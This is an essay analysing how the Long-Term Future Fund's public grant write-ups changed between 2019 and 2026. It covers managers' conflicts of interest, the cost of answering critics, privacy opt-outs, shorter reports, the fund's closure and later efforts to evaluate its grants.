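The lack of disagreement in the second step may mean that the managers were honest about their ties, or that colleagues found it awkward to disagree. A manager who withdraws from a vote can still promote the grant. According to the write-up of Flexman's grant, the committee made it mainly on Habryka's recommendation, so the person with the closest tie to the applicant also had the most influence.

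The fund's managers disclosed conflicts more clearly in August. Three of Zhu's four write-ups in the report for that round end with a note labelled as a potential conflict of interest. Stag Lynn, who received $23,000 to build technical skills for AI safety, had lived with Zhu for about six weeks and done odd jobs for him. Conor White-Sullivan, whose note-taking company Roam Research received $10,000, was a friend and former housemate. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student who received $20,000 to study complex systems, had been Zhu's friend since they were undergraduates.

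Only Lynn's grant came with a second assessment. Habryka wrote that Lynn had done well in mathematics olympiads and had helped SPARC and ESPR choose strong participants and improve their teaching. Unlike the first assessor, Habryka was not living with Lynn, but he knew Lynn too and had taken part in SPARC events, so both opinions came from the same network. A reviewer who had never met Lynn would have been more useful.

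The reader who had asked about conflicts said the answer helped them decide how far to trust the fund and whether to donate, and that they would have liked to see it in the report. Habryka had felt odd about emphasising such an informal procedure. He said CEA was drafting a formal policy with stricter rules for managers who recommended grants to their own organisations or closely related ones. The managers were also discussing their own rules, and he expected to have something more formal by the next round.

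CEA's draft would presumably have applied to Habryka's tie to CFAR, but it did not cover most of the personal ties that the managers had been flagging. Habryka expected to keep judging these case by case because they varied so much. Donors who worried about grants to friends and housemates would still have to rely on the managers to report such ties.

### Whether disclosure caused the criticism

The disclosed ties do not seem to have provoked the criticism. Nobody in the April thread objected specifically to the closest ones, such as that Habryka lived with Flexman or that Zhu had been in business with Srinivasan. The anonymous commenter who dismissed the list with "Wow" complained of money for "someones friend", but meant Eli Tyre, whose write-up does not mention a friendship. Lee's grant drew the accusation of sinecures, although Habryka had said that he hardly knew her work.

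Habryka's openness did set off the broader argument about networks, which began with his own remark about who had succeeded. But the managers had already chosen the recipients by then. Wage also relied on trusted contacts. He supported the grants to Avin and Caviola by citing unnamed people the managers trusted, and no one accused him of favouring insiders. Donors knew less about those recommendations than about the one for Flexman, where they could see who had vouched for him and why Habryka might be biased.

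The disclosures also let donors estimate how much money went to recipients with disclosed ties. Flexman and Srinivasan received $50,000 between them, about 6% of the $875,150 that CEA paid out in April, according to the fund's page. Adding CFAR brings the share to 23%. In August, the three recipients with ties to Zhu received $53,000, or 13% of the $415,697 paid in that round. These are minimum figures because they include only the ties that the managers chose to mention, so the same calculation would give zero for a fund that disclosed nothing.

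## The case that public detail costs too much

A fund that disclosed nothing would give its critics less to ask about. The discussion under the Long-Term Future Fund's April post had passed 180 comments when one reader audited the grants, and it later reached 242. Some readers feared that so much scrutiny would end the openness they admired. Funders also have other reasons to publish less, because detailed write-ups take time, expose the people they support and tempt them to choose grants that look respectable.

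### How criticism might discourage openness

One warning came from an admirer, the reader who had found the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell. This reader, whom others called Ben, objected in the thread under the Long-Term Future Fund's post that Habryka now had to defend all his write-ups, sometimes against petty or rude comments. Since the managers had so little time, Ben expected this to discourage them from writing such reports again. He asked people who valued openness but had not donated to the fund to follow four rules:

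- Read the write-ups even more charitably than usual.
- Phrase each question so that it is easy to answer.
- Leave out unimportant questions.
- Choose a tone that causes as little stress as possible.

Exempting donors was reasonable, since their money paid for the grants. But managers usually can't tell which commenters are donors, and the fund also wanted prospective donors to judge its work.

Another commenter suspected that EA Funds had struggled to find managers partly because earlier ones had met such hostility online. The commenter argued that managers would be harder to recruit and would leave sooner if readers attacked every grant at length. This was a guess, and Beckstead had given different reasons for doing so little with his two funds. The commenter wanted critics to suggest improvements for future grants instead of dwelling on past ones, and to spend at least as much time on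 the grants they liked. More discussion of the good grants would have added to the comments Habryka had to read. Strictly avoiding discussion of past grants would have been a mistake, because they are the best evidence of what a fund should change.

A third commenter compared the critics to a parent who, when their grown-up child calls, complains about not hearing from them more often, which makes the next call less likely. This commenter expected some of the comments to make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to discuss those reasons with readers. Applicants who expected ridicule might also refuse to let the fund discuss them in public.

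The argument is persuasive because a manager can avoid most of the criticism by writing less, without making better grants. A complaint that a reader posts in a minute can also take half an hour to answer. Even if every reader wants openness, together they may ask for more of it than a volunteer is willing to give.

### Whether managers need unpolished criticism

One reader asked critics to turn their complaints into general rules. Habryka agreed that the discussion should end in policies the fund could adopt, but he thought people should feel free to post their first reactions, since a good criticism can be hard to turn into a rule. Asking more of critics would have been inconsistent, because he was asking readers to accept grants based partly on impressions he couldn't fully explain.

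When someone replied that people should filter their first reactions, Habryka clarified what he meant. He suggested a sequence modelled on nonviolent communication, a method for discussing conflicts without blame:

1. State what you have observed.
2. Say how you felt about it.
3. Explain how you interpret that feeling and what it implies.
4. Make a request based on that interpretation.

Under Habryka's sequence, commenters could stop after any step but shouldn't jump straight to a judgement or a demand. The other person found this clearer but still wanted people to think carefully before commenting on sensitive topics. The anonymous list of grants that ended in "Wow" was mostly observations followed by a reaction, so it would almost have passed Habryka's test. His sequence therefore would not have kept out much contempt.

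A prospective applicant argued that the managers needed all the criticism they could get, because nobody improves without it and it hurts only people who have not accepted that progress requires failure. The applicant said managers should therefore cherish even bad-faith comments, and that the community could help by celebrating their willingness to face scrutiny. Another commenter replied that on a post with more than 100 comments, better feedback would improve decisions more than additional feedback would.

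That answer seems right. Colbourn's account of how the newspapers had approached the EA Hotel changed Habryka's mind because it contained facts he did not know. Unexplained objections would not have changed it, even if there had been many of them. Telling volunteers that they should enjoy being criticised will not make them stay either.

After the discussion slowed, a reader asked the managers which comments had helped and which had been unnecessary or emotionally draining. The reader also asked whether they could keep up this level of detail and discussion in every round. Habryka replied that he had complicated thoughts, but was "quite happy" with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well. He was short of time and put off a fuller answer until the next set of write-ups.

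Habryka, the manager who received most of the criticism, did not report being harmed by it. His reply is weaker evidence about how criticism would affect anyone who might replace him. The commenter who made the comparison with the parent had already described Habryka as unusually willing to deal with complaints, and the prediction was mainly about people who were less willing.

### The hours spent explaining

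The demand the write-ups placed on Habryka's time was already visible in April. He did not manage to write up his general views on forecasting platforms, although they mattered to three of the grants, and he regretted having no time to describe all of MIRI's other projects. He also wrote that with even slightly more time for evaluation, he would probably have talked to Lummis, whose grant he felt least sure about.

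There is no record of how long the write-ups took, so the following is a rough estimate. At 500 finished words an hour, the 8,900 or so words that were not quotations would have taken about 18 hours. Answering 60 comments at ten minutes each would have taken another ten. The total of 28 hours is about a third of the 80 hours the committee spent on the whole round. Habryka estimated that checking an unknown applicant takes five to ten hours, so 28 hours would have been enough to check three to six of them.

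These rates are guesses, and Pace did some of the writing. The writing also helped with evaluation to some extent, since people sometimes notice that a reason is weak only when they try to write it down. Still, an unpaid manager with a full-time job has to give up other activities to make time for write-ups.

One reader asked whether Habryka was paid and proposed that the fund publish detailed reports, the community ask questions, and a paid representative of the managers answer them all. Habryka said he was not paid and doubted that pay would make much difference to any of the managers, except perhaps Zhu. He said they had given up most of their earning potential to work in effective altruism, so they were in effect already donating everything above a certain level of income, and Wage and Fallshaw were literally doing so.

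The reader replied that paying the managers to answer questions would make it a formal duty, like a government ombudsman's. The community was relying on the managers to care about doing it, the reader said, and Habryka's successor might need the money. The reader admitted that paying for engagement could have odd effects. For instance, a manager whose pay depended on answering comments might write many short answers and few useful ones. Another commenter thought pay should be dealt with through the managers' day jobs, unless running the fund became somebody's actual job.

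Habryka was probably right that money would not motivate this committee, but the proposal was also meant to protect the practice after he left. Still, money would not have given busy committee members more time. The fund could have hired someone else to answer questions, but readers might then have received more answers while learning less about the real reasons for grants. A hire could have explained the voting procedure or the minimum grant, but only Habryka could say why Salvatier's recommendation had convinced him to support Flexman.

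The fund later took public questions in a format that limits the work. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023), Linch Zhang announced that most of the fund's grantmakers had set aside time to answer questions, and planned one round of answers for a Monday and another for that Friday. Managers can fit scheduled rounds around other jobs more easily than an open-ended thread, and several people share the work.

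### Weaknesses published under people's names

A manager who publishes doubts about a grant gets credit for candour, but the doubts can damage the recipient's reputation. Habryka wrote that he had not seen clear evidence of the quality of Lummis's judgment. He also knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the community around Kocherga, the Moscow centre, though he thought the language barrier might explain this. An employer or another funder may find one of these comments years later and not read the rest of the write-up.

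The sentence about Lummis could also mislead strangers. The fund was looking for people without strong track records, so a lack of clear evidence was normal for its applicants. Regular readers would know this, but someone who had only searched for a name would not.

Lee had more to lose from publication than most. Habryka published part of her application, including details about her health that donors did not need to judge her projects. The report also came out before CEA had finished its checks, so she faced public doubts about whether she deserved the money before anyone knew if the fund could pay her. The fund never paid her. The managers could have avoided this by waiting for CEA to approve the grants before publishing.

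The write-ups could affect even people outside the round. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. He had previously asked for money to work with another group, RAISE, and Habryka said he was sceptical of the product RAISE was developing and thought Miles could use his talent better elsewhere. This helps explain the grant, but it also meant that a funder criticised RAISE in public without giving any argument RAISE could answer.

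Anna Salamon made Habryka doubt his remark about her reduced role at CFAR, but he still left it in the report. He handled the EA Hotel better by showing Colbourn his criticism before publishing it and encouraging him to post a reply. If the managers had sent every recipient a draft, they could have caught mistakes and removed private details with a few emails.

Nobody in the April discussion reported losing a job or a donor because of this exposure. That is only weak evidence that no one did, because recipients who hope for another grant have good reason not to complain about their funder in public.

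### What the fund later kept private

In 2021, EA Funds began letting grant recipients opt out of public reports. abergal and Jonas_ (2021) wrote in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that choosing privacy would very rarely affect the chances of funding for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly reduce them for established organisations. Organisations could also ask the funds to leave individuals' names out of a public report.

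EA Funds said there were many valid reasons for not wanting a report, and invited applications from people whom the reports had discouraged. This is better evidence of deterrence than the 2019 predictions, because it comes from people who dealt with applicants. However, it supports the case for privacy in general more than the case for short write-ups, since some people may not want the public to know they received a grant at all.

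Some donors disliked the change. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, one donor asked whether the funds now understood why people hesitated to give to a fund that didn't disclose where its money went. Another person suggested publishing totals without names, such as $100,000 in a quarter for individuals' mental health. Someone from the fund liked the idea but wanted recipients to be able to opt out of even very broad categories.

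A donor also asked for a way to fund only publicly reported grants. The fund replied that this would probably change nothing, because it made few private grants and other donors' money would cover them. Suppose the fund spends $95 on public grants and $5 on private ones. A donor who reserves $10 for public grants frees $10 of other donors' money, which is more than enough for the private ones. The fund was right about where the money would go, but its reply does not help donors who want to check how the fund spends it.

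Managers have even stronger reasons to keep quiet about the people they turn down. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) warned other donors that when a fairly well-known project has no funding, it is sometimes because existing grantmakers have examined and rejected it, and that their reasons may include sensitive private information. Linch wrote that making such reasons public is often "imprudent, impractical, or straightforwardly unethical".

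"Adverse selection" means that the options still available are worse than average because better-informed people have already chosen. Suppose ten of 100 projects have a serious hidden problem. Established funders discover eight of these and reject them, and they also turn down 12 sound projects for ordinary reasons. Of the 20 unfunded projects left for a new donor, 40% have a serious problem, compared with 10% of the original group.

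Secrecy does harm in these cases because the donor would benefit greatly from knowing the funders' reasons. Habryka's practice in 2019 of publishing feedback only with the applicant's consent does not solve the problem, because applicants with something serious to hide are the least likely to agree. Funders can ask one another in private, and one reader of Linch's post became somewhat more inclined to do so. This reader also argued that bad grants matter less if a donor is looking for a rare great success. That is true when a failed project only wastes money, but not when it hurts someone.

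### Why funders may prefer grants that are easy to defend

The most fundamental objection to detailed public reasons is that they may change which grants a funder makes. Holden Karnofsky put it best in his 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving", published by Open Philanthropy. He considered a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, but nine times out of ten the second achieves nothing and leaves the funder with no result to point to.

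Karnofsky did not expect to be able to justify all such grants fully in writing. He feared that his staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid grants that looked too hard to explain, especially when the case was complex and relied on many scattered pieces of information. He added that causes that are easy to explain to outsiders probably have broad appeal, so other funders are likely to support them already. A funder who avoids grants that are hard to explain therefore tends to miss neglected opportunities.

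Karnofsky's example was Open Philanthropy's work on macroeconomic stabilisation, the policies governments and central banks use to limit recessions and inflation. The staff had formed their views over years of reading and talking to experts. He thought some approaches to the subject remained neglected partly because it was difficult, and that this neglect helped make it attractive to a foundation.

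Open Philanthropy tried to prevent the bias by separating decisions from explanations. Staff recommended grants in internal documents, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other employees turned the documents into public write-ups. Karnofsky still wanted the write-ups to give the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process, and to tell readers how they could reach a confident opinion of their own. For its criminal justice work, for instance, the foundation explained why it relied on a specialist, Chloe Cockburn, without trying to document everything she had learned.

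Habryka dealt with the same temptation by writing the public explanations himself and giving his real reasons instead of more defensible ones. Someone who aims only to report the real reason for a grant does not have to avoid grants that are hard to justify persuasively, but he still has to face readers who are not persuaded. At Open Philanthropy, where someone else wrote the explanation, the decision-maker had less to fear, but outsiders had to trust that the writer had not replaced the real reasons with more respectable ones.

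The two funders also treated friendships differently. Karnofsky argued that asking friends to stay out of decisions would deprive him of some of his best advice, and he wanted staff to tell the people making a decision about their ties. But from August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, so outsiders could not have calculated what share of its money went to friends, although they could for the Long-Term Future Fund.

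Karnofsky was writing mainly for major philanthropists, who have time to study a cause in depth. He accepted that the foundation's write-ups would not always persuade individual donors who did not already trust it. The Long-Term Future Fund depended on individual donors, so it had more reason than the foundation to explain itself to them.

He presented his fear about staff as a bias to guard against, but gave no example of a grant that Open Philanthropy had missed because of it. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept his broader approach and still describes its giving as hits-based.

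The fund's behaviour in 2019 gives some evidence against the fear that publishing detailed reasons makes managers timid. The managers recommended the HPMOR grant when they were about to publish their reasons in detail. After readers attacked Lee's grant, the managers recommended a revised version of it in the next round. However, outsiders cannot see the projects that a manager quietly dropped.

The harm from such caution would depend on which grants it affects. If a manager replaces one of the weakest grants in a round with a safer one just below the cut-off, the loss is small, since Habryka thought the next grants on the list were at most 20% less valuable. On a $30,000 grant, that is like wasting up to $6,000. The loss could be far larger if the manager gives up early on an idea that sounds absurd to almost everyone and never works out what it might be worth.

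## Why the reports became shorter after 2019

Some readers had feared that the long write-ups would not last, and they did not, though not necessarily for the reason those readers expected. On 5 January 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund posted its November round on the forum as "short grant writeups". Habryka wrote all fifteen, in about 2,060 words. They averaged about 140 words each, compared with 760 for his April 2019 write-ups, and at most three were as long as the shortest of those.

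He said the managers had too little time for the usual detail because they had been reorganising the fund, discussing its scope and coordinating fundraising. He planned to publish fuller explanations within a few weeks and thought his colleagues might do the same.

### Fifteen short write-ups and a promise

The largest grant of the round, $62,000, went to Sam Hilton, who ran a group on future generations in the British Parliament. Habryka explained the grant in 58 words. He wrote that many members of Parliament had found the group useful and that the money would pay for its staff and other costs. He mentioned no doubts and no conditions for renewal.

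The AI Safety Camp's third grant came with a 61-word explanation. In April 2019 Habryka had worried that a mediocre camp could do lasting damage to the field in Europe. Now he wrote that more past participants had replied to him, mostly positively, and that he had come to think projects of this kind were more important than he had believed, though he did not explain why.

In ten of the fifteen write-ups, Habryka relied at least partly on testimonials, references or other feedback, mostly from people he did not name. Wage had explained his own grants in much the same way in April. Habryka was still careful about some of this evidence. Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a therapist, received $40,000 to treat people working on the long-term future. His clients had written to the fund through a separate channel, so he could not choose to send only the favourable letters. Lynette Bye's published testimonials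 had lacked this safeguard.

The report drew about a dozen comments, compared with 242 in April, and none was hostile. One reader offered "kudos for another lengthy write up". Another found two mistakes in the list of grants, which described Hilton's project as fiction writing and showed Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's grant as $23,000 instead of $20,000. The wrong amount helps explain why the round has two published totals. The larger one, $471,000, is correct if her grant is counted as $23,000 and the grant to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians, is counted as $52,000 instead of the $50,000 on the fund's page.

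The longest exchange under the Long-Term Future Fund's post began when a reader noticed that few recipients were large organisations with earlier grants, and asked who should fund medium-sized groups. Habryka first argued that small projects were the most neglected, because other funders concentrated on organisations. After a private conversation with the reader, he said more simply that few medium-sized organisations applied, and that he thought the applications he did see were mostly weaker than those from individuals and small projects. In April he had included general beliefs like these in the write-ups themselves.

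Someone else asked what would count as success for a grant to write fiction. Habryka hoped to answer this in the longer write-ups. He expected a quieter January and had set aside time in February.

The longer write-ups had still not appeared when the next report came out. In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), Habryka said that the pandemic had disrupted his plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about the value it could add, for reasons he hoped to explain later. He put the chance that he would write anything longer for that round or the next at only about 40%.

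He seems never to have published the longer versions. The fund's page for the November round still has the short versions and the promise of more within weeks, and none of the posts listed as linking to the forum version contains a longer set of write-ups. The pandemic can only partly explain this, because "a few weeks" from 5 January had run out by the end of February, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March.

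### A return to detail, then one line per grant

The April 2020 write-ups averaged about 200 words, more than November's, although Habryka wrote only four of the twelve. Wage and Toner each wrote two of about 160 words, roughly twice their averages a year earlier. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI safety who was a manager on a trial basis, averaged about 220 words, more than Habryka's 175.

The new authors also published doubts. Gleave supported a test of how well language models predict human moral judgments, but he worried that researchers might take a good score as proof that they had solved the problem of teaching values to AI. Vollmer, still an adviser, backed an encyclopedia of effective altruism but estimated only a 35% chance that anyone would maintain it well in the longer term.

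Gleave became a permanent manager, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, joined him. According to EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), the fund had looked for people with strong backgrounds in AI safety so that it could evaluate grants more carefully. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) covers only ten grants, but the managers had received three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many good ones.

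Bergal was chair by the time of EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), which covers 27 grants. The managers warned that many of the write-ups were very detailed, and encouraged people who wanted a less detailed write-up of their own grant to apply anyway. They also showed each write-up to the grant recipient before publishing it.

Bergal, Habryka and colleagues repeated the warning about detail for another 18 grants in their *July 2021* report. It did not come out until January 2022, and the managers admitted that it was substantially delayed. They had also stopped working in rounds and now accepted applications at any time, so they no longer had a natural point at which to write reports.

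The Long-Term Future Fund took even longer to publish its next report, which came out in August 2022 and covered 34 grants from the second half of 2021. The managers wrote less about each grant than they usually had because they had made more grants and had limited time. They expected to keep giving most grants a one-sentence summary and to write more about large or especially interesting ones.

By August 2023 the fund also had a public database of its grants. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered sixteen months and 327 grants, fifteen of them with longer write-ups. Most of the others had one line in a table listing the recipient, purpose, amount and date. The oldest of these grants was about nineteen months old when donors first read about it in a report.

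Applicants wrote most of the one-line descriptions themselves, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained above a similar table in a later report. The 2019 reports also had such a line above each write-up, so the new format kept the applicant's description of the project and dropped the manager's reasons for funding it.

One entry describes a $100,000 grant to Conor Sullivan to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. The fund explained this grant in 17 words, though it was more than three times the size of the HPMOR grant. Readers had been able to argue with Habryka about HPMOR point by point, but here they had little to discuss except the cost.

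A short entry can also mislead. The 2023 table lists $138,000 for Solomon Sia to lobby the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, and legalise prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Zhang's longer write-up in the same report describes $71,000 for Sia to consult experts and officials and recommend changes to the rules. These may be two grants or two versions of one, but someone who read only the table would expect a lobbying campaign with nearly twice the funding Zhang describes.

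The fifteen longer write-ups were in some ways as open as those of 2019. Zhang published his notes from March 2022 on a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets, a site for betting with play money, and added in June 2023 that he had grown more confused about its value. Habryka wrote more than 800 words on a $220,000 grant to Alex Turner, but regretted that he had no room to explain how Turner's research had changed his mind. He also used the write-up to justify four other grants to Turner, because only one of them had been explained publicly.

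*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported on 141 grants. Zhang wrote all the longer explanations, six on the fund's page and a seventh in the LessWrong version, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed them. In one, he described a disagreement over $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a charity that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The manager who investigated the grant strongly supported it, but two others who studied it in detail were unconvinced. The grant passed a vote, in keeping with the fund's habit of backing a project when one manager is very excited and the rest are neutral. In 2019, by contrast, GCRI never found out what the managers who opposed its application had thought.

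The table summarises these changes. The word counts exclude headings and include quotations from applications.

| Report | Published | Grants explained or listed | Named authors | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | April 2019 | 23 | 4 | about 540 words per grant |
| August 2019 | autumn 2019 | 14 | 3 | long write-ups, nine of them by Habryka |
| November 2019 | January 2020 | 15 | 1 | about 140 words per grant |
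| April 2020 | spring 2020 | 12 | 5 | about 200 words per grant |
| July 2021 | January 2022 | 18 | 5 | many "very detailed" write-ups |
| Late 2021 | August 2022 | 34 | 4 | shorter, with one sentence for many grants |
| April 2023 | August 2023 | 327 | 6 | 15 longer write-ups, one line for most others |
| March 2024 | June 2024 | 141 | 9 | 7 longer write-ups, one line for most others |

### Time, numbers, one author and the critics

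The managers usually cited a lack of time, as Habryka did in January 2020 and Bergal's team did in 2022. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues at a sister fund for community projects wrote in *EA Infrastructure Fund* that detailed reports "trade off directly with our grantmaking ability", and published less detail on their grants of May to August 2021 for this reason.

These statements are credible, but they don't explain why the change came when it did. The managers were also short of time in April 2019, yet Habryka still wrote at length. By the end of that year, the write-ups were no longer among his top priorities.

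A growing number of grants cannot explain why the reports first became shorter, because the fund made fewer grants in November 2019 and April 2020 than it had recommended in April 2019. The numbers of applications and grants matter much more from 2022 onwards. Bergal and colleagues counted an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. The fund was then paying about 20 grants a month, compared with four a month in 2019.

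Write-ups for all 327 grants, at the average length of those from April 2019, would have come to about 178,000 words. At 500 words an hour, this is some 355 hours of writing, or slightly less than four hours a month for each of the six authors. The part-time managers could perhaps have found those hours, but only by spending less time assessing applications, and applicants were already waiting about a month for an answer. Understandably, they chose to explain fifteen grants properly and list the others.

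The first drop in average write-up length, in November 2019, came entirely from Habryka writing less about each grant, since he had not yet left and wrote the whole report. By April 2020 he was also writing about fewer grants. If he had written his four write-ups in that report at his old length, the average would have been about 390 words instead of 200. His shorter write-ups therefore account for slightly more than half of the fall since April 2019, and his smaller share of the work accounts for most of the rest.

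This is the best explanation for 2020, and Habryka gave it himself when he announced that he was cutting back. It is weaker for later years. By 2021, Bergal and Gleave had joined, Habryka was one of several authors, and the managers were again describing many of their write-ups as very detailed. Habryka may have written some of the longest, but the detailed write-ups clearly continued after he decided to do less.

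Readers predicted in April 2019 that hostile comments would make the reports shorter, but no manager ever gave this as the reason. The timing also counts against it. Most of the criticism came in April, yet the August report was still long and full of published doubts, and in between Habryka said he was happy with the reception. If the hostile comments had driven him to write less, he would probably have started in August. He might have tired of them more slowly, and the "variety of reasons" he mentioned without explanation in 2020 could include this, but nothing he wrote at the time supports it.

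Recipients' privacy also influenced the reports, but later and in a different way. Recipients could not opt out until November 2021, almost two years after the first short report. In the thread under the EA Funds announcement, a manager explained that some people feared for future jobs, and others needed money for mental health support and did not want this widely known. The manager thought the benefits of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

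The managers gave fewer reasons for their grants mostly because of the number of grants and because they chose to spend their time on other work. Recipients could opt out of the reports, but only two had done so in the report on late 2021, when the write-ups of other grants were already shorter. Privacy does explain many of the missing names. By the 2023 report, 52 recipients had asked the fund not to publish anything about them, and more than 65 entries in the table gave the name only as "Anonymous".

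### What readers asked for

Some readers had asked for the kind of list that replaced the write-ups. In 2022 a forum user wondered whether the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund had stopped reporting for lack of capacity. Another replied that a list of names, amounts and titles would be much better than nothing, and that the managers should not "let perfect be the enemy of the good". A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund liked the idea and promised to strongly consider it.

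The same reader proposed publishing the list every couple of months and having the managers explain only the grants that people asked about. This is a sensible way to save time, but it would bring back the open-ended questioning that took up so much of Habryka's time in April 2019. It also depends on readers noticing from a single line that a grant needs explaining. A third person suggested paying someone to tidy up the managers' rough notes, which would have kept more of the real reasons than a list does.

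One critic complained that three of the four EA Funds had published no grant reports for about a year. After learning that the database had replaced the reports, the critic withdrew the complaint and supported the change.

Critics were much angrier about grants they could not see. In a comment on the EA Funds announcement, one called the fund "a black box" and said that, for all anyone knew, it could be paying charities run by the managers' friends. In 2019, donors could work out a minimum figure for such grants from the managers' published ties to grantees. The interim head of EA Funds replied that private donors paid for the private grants, that most recipients did not opt out of public reporting, and that trustees oversaw the large grants. The interim head also said the funds were mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgment.

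Someone then quoted the website of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The site recommended expert-run funds to "most people" and listed EA Funds first, but most people cannot judge individual fund managers. Morgan had made nearly the same objection to the HPMOR grant in 2019. Zhang conceded that there seemed to be a mismatch, though he thought outsiders could assess the animal welfare and global health funds more easily. The mismatch had become more serious since 2019 because newcomers could no longer read the reasons for most grants.

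Another critic compared the managers' appeal to trust with a conman's. But this critic did not want the old write-ups back, and thought it neither necessary nor desirable to publish the full reasoning for a grant, as long as the fund accounted for the money. The comparison hurt Zhang, who replied that he could not disprove such a suspicion without sophisticated audits and information he did not have, and that the fund was already much more public than the vast majority of institutions.

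He later became less comfortable with secrecy himself. In the 2024 report he spent about 450 words on a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. He wrote that he did not love making anonymous grants and suspected that some people now asked for anonymity merely because public funding could be annoying. Another manager disagreed. Zhang put anonymous grants at about 10% of the total. But Zhang and colleagues also reported that 25 recipients, or 18% of the grants paid, had asked for anonymity, and that another 13 had wanted no public report.

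The managers had meanwhile found other ways to explain their grantmaking. They wrote posts about what the fund would support with additional money, and described hypothetical grants that it would narrowly reject. Such examples can show donors how strong a grant must be to get funded, and the managers can assess them frankly without putting a real applicant's job at risk. But nobody can check later whether a hypothetical grant succeeded, or whether the managers would really have rejected it.

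### The fund in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 report appears to have been the fund's last. The managers were still inviting applications that December, in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (2024), and said they would decide within a month and a half of the deadline. In February 2025, an applicant noticed a warning on the application page that the fund could not make grants running past the end of August.

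The Long-Term Future Fund had closed by October 2026. It no longer accepts applications or donations, though its past reports are still online. A notice from EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, directs visitors to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the managers had decided to step back because many other funders now supported work on AI safety and they thought they had more valuable things to do. The post's author also found that unusual grants, such as those to individuals or companies, created legal and reputational risks for CEA, and so had increasingly limited which grants they were willing to consider.

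About $3.7 million remained, of which about $0.9 million went to the successor. The managers kept control of the other roughly $2.8 million and planned to spend most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. A funder can therefore allocate money by trusting an evaluator's ranking, without reading any reasons for it.

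EA Funds gave the successor a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and Lundin's team should build a record of its own. How much of that record outsiders can judge will depend on how the new fund explains its grants, which the closing announcement does not cover.

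## What the write-ups allowed outsiders to check later

Outsiders can judge a fund's record only if somebody finds out what became of its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report included no general plan for doing this. When Habryka mentioned later checks, he usually tied them to a new application, as he did for McCaslin and Lee. He also wanted to talk more with Kocherga's organisers before the fund made similar grants.

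At least four of the fifteen grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its November round went to earlier recipients. McCaslin received another $40,000 after Habryka had seen positive testimonials and early drafts of two pieces of research, one of which compared evolution with the training of AI systems. He seems to have kept his promise to look at her output, but readers could not check his judgment that the drafts were promising because she had not yet published them.

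The fund gave Roam Research $20,000, and the managers said they did not plan to fund it again because it could seek money elsewhere. Habryka soon reported in the comments that Roam's founder had emailed him to say the company had raised its first investment round, partly because the grant had given it time to do so. The write-up was short, but it gives one of the clearest examples in the 2019 reports of an expectation that came true.

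Checking on recipients when they apply for renewal saves time, because managers investigate only when they have a decision to make. But this misses recipients whose projects failed and who never applied again, and those who did so well that they found a richer funder. A reader of a later report thought few independent researchers had received a second or third grant. If so, the managers may never have looked closely at what most of these researchers did with their first grant.

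### Why the managers did not make forecasts

Written forecasts would have made later checks easier, and Open Philanthropy had begun making them for its own grants by 2016. In the discussion *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, Habryka said that the fund had not done this. Writing a useful set of forecasts for LessWrong had taken him at least five to ten hours, and he expected five managers who often disagreed to need a long time to agree on a precise definition of success. At five to ten hours per grant, forecasts for the 23 grants in the April round would have taken 115 to 230 hours, compared with the roughly 80 hours the committee had spent on the whole round.

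The person who had asked did not see why the managers needed to agree, since each could forecast whichever outcome they thought made sense. Someone else suggested a much quicker question, whether the manager would still be very excited about the grant in 12, 24 or 120 months. Better still, a trusted person outside the fund could give the later rating. Managers could answer in minutes and later learn how good their judgment was, but outsiders would learn little unless the fund published the answers.

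The fund kept its scores, which ran from -5 to +5. One manager hoped to examine past grants on which the scores had differed widely, to find out whether the committee should look for consensus or back anything that one member was excited about. Habryka's comparison of two voting methods in April could not settle this, because it measured only which grants the managers chose, not how they turned out.

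### Sempere's evaluation

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what the grants of November 2018 and April 2019 had achieved. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, had suggested the project. Gooen had received $70,000 in April 2019 and $20,000 a few months earlier.

Sempere searched for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and consulted few people. He wanted to see how much an outsider could learn this way, and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000, presumably including Gooen's, because of possible conflicts of interest. The table shows how he rated the rest.

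| Sempere's rating | Funding | Share of funding | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Below what was hoped | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
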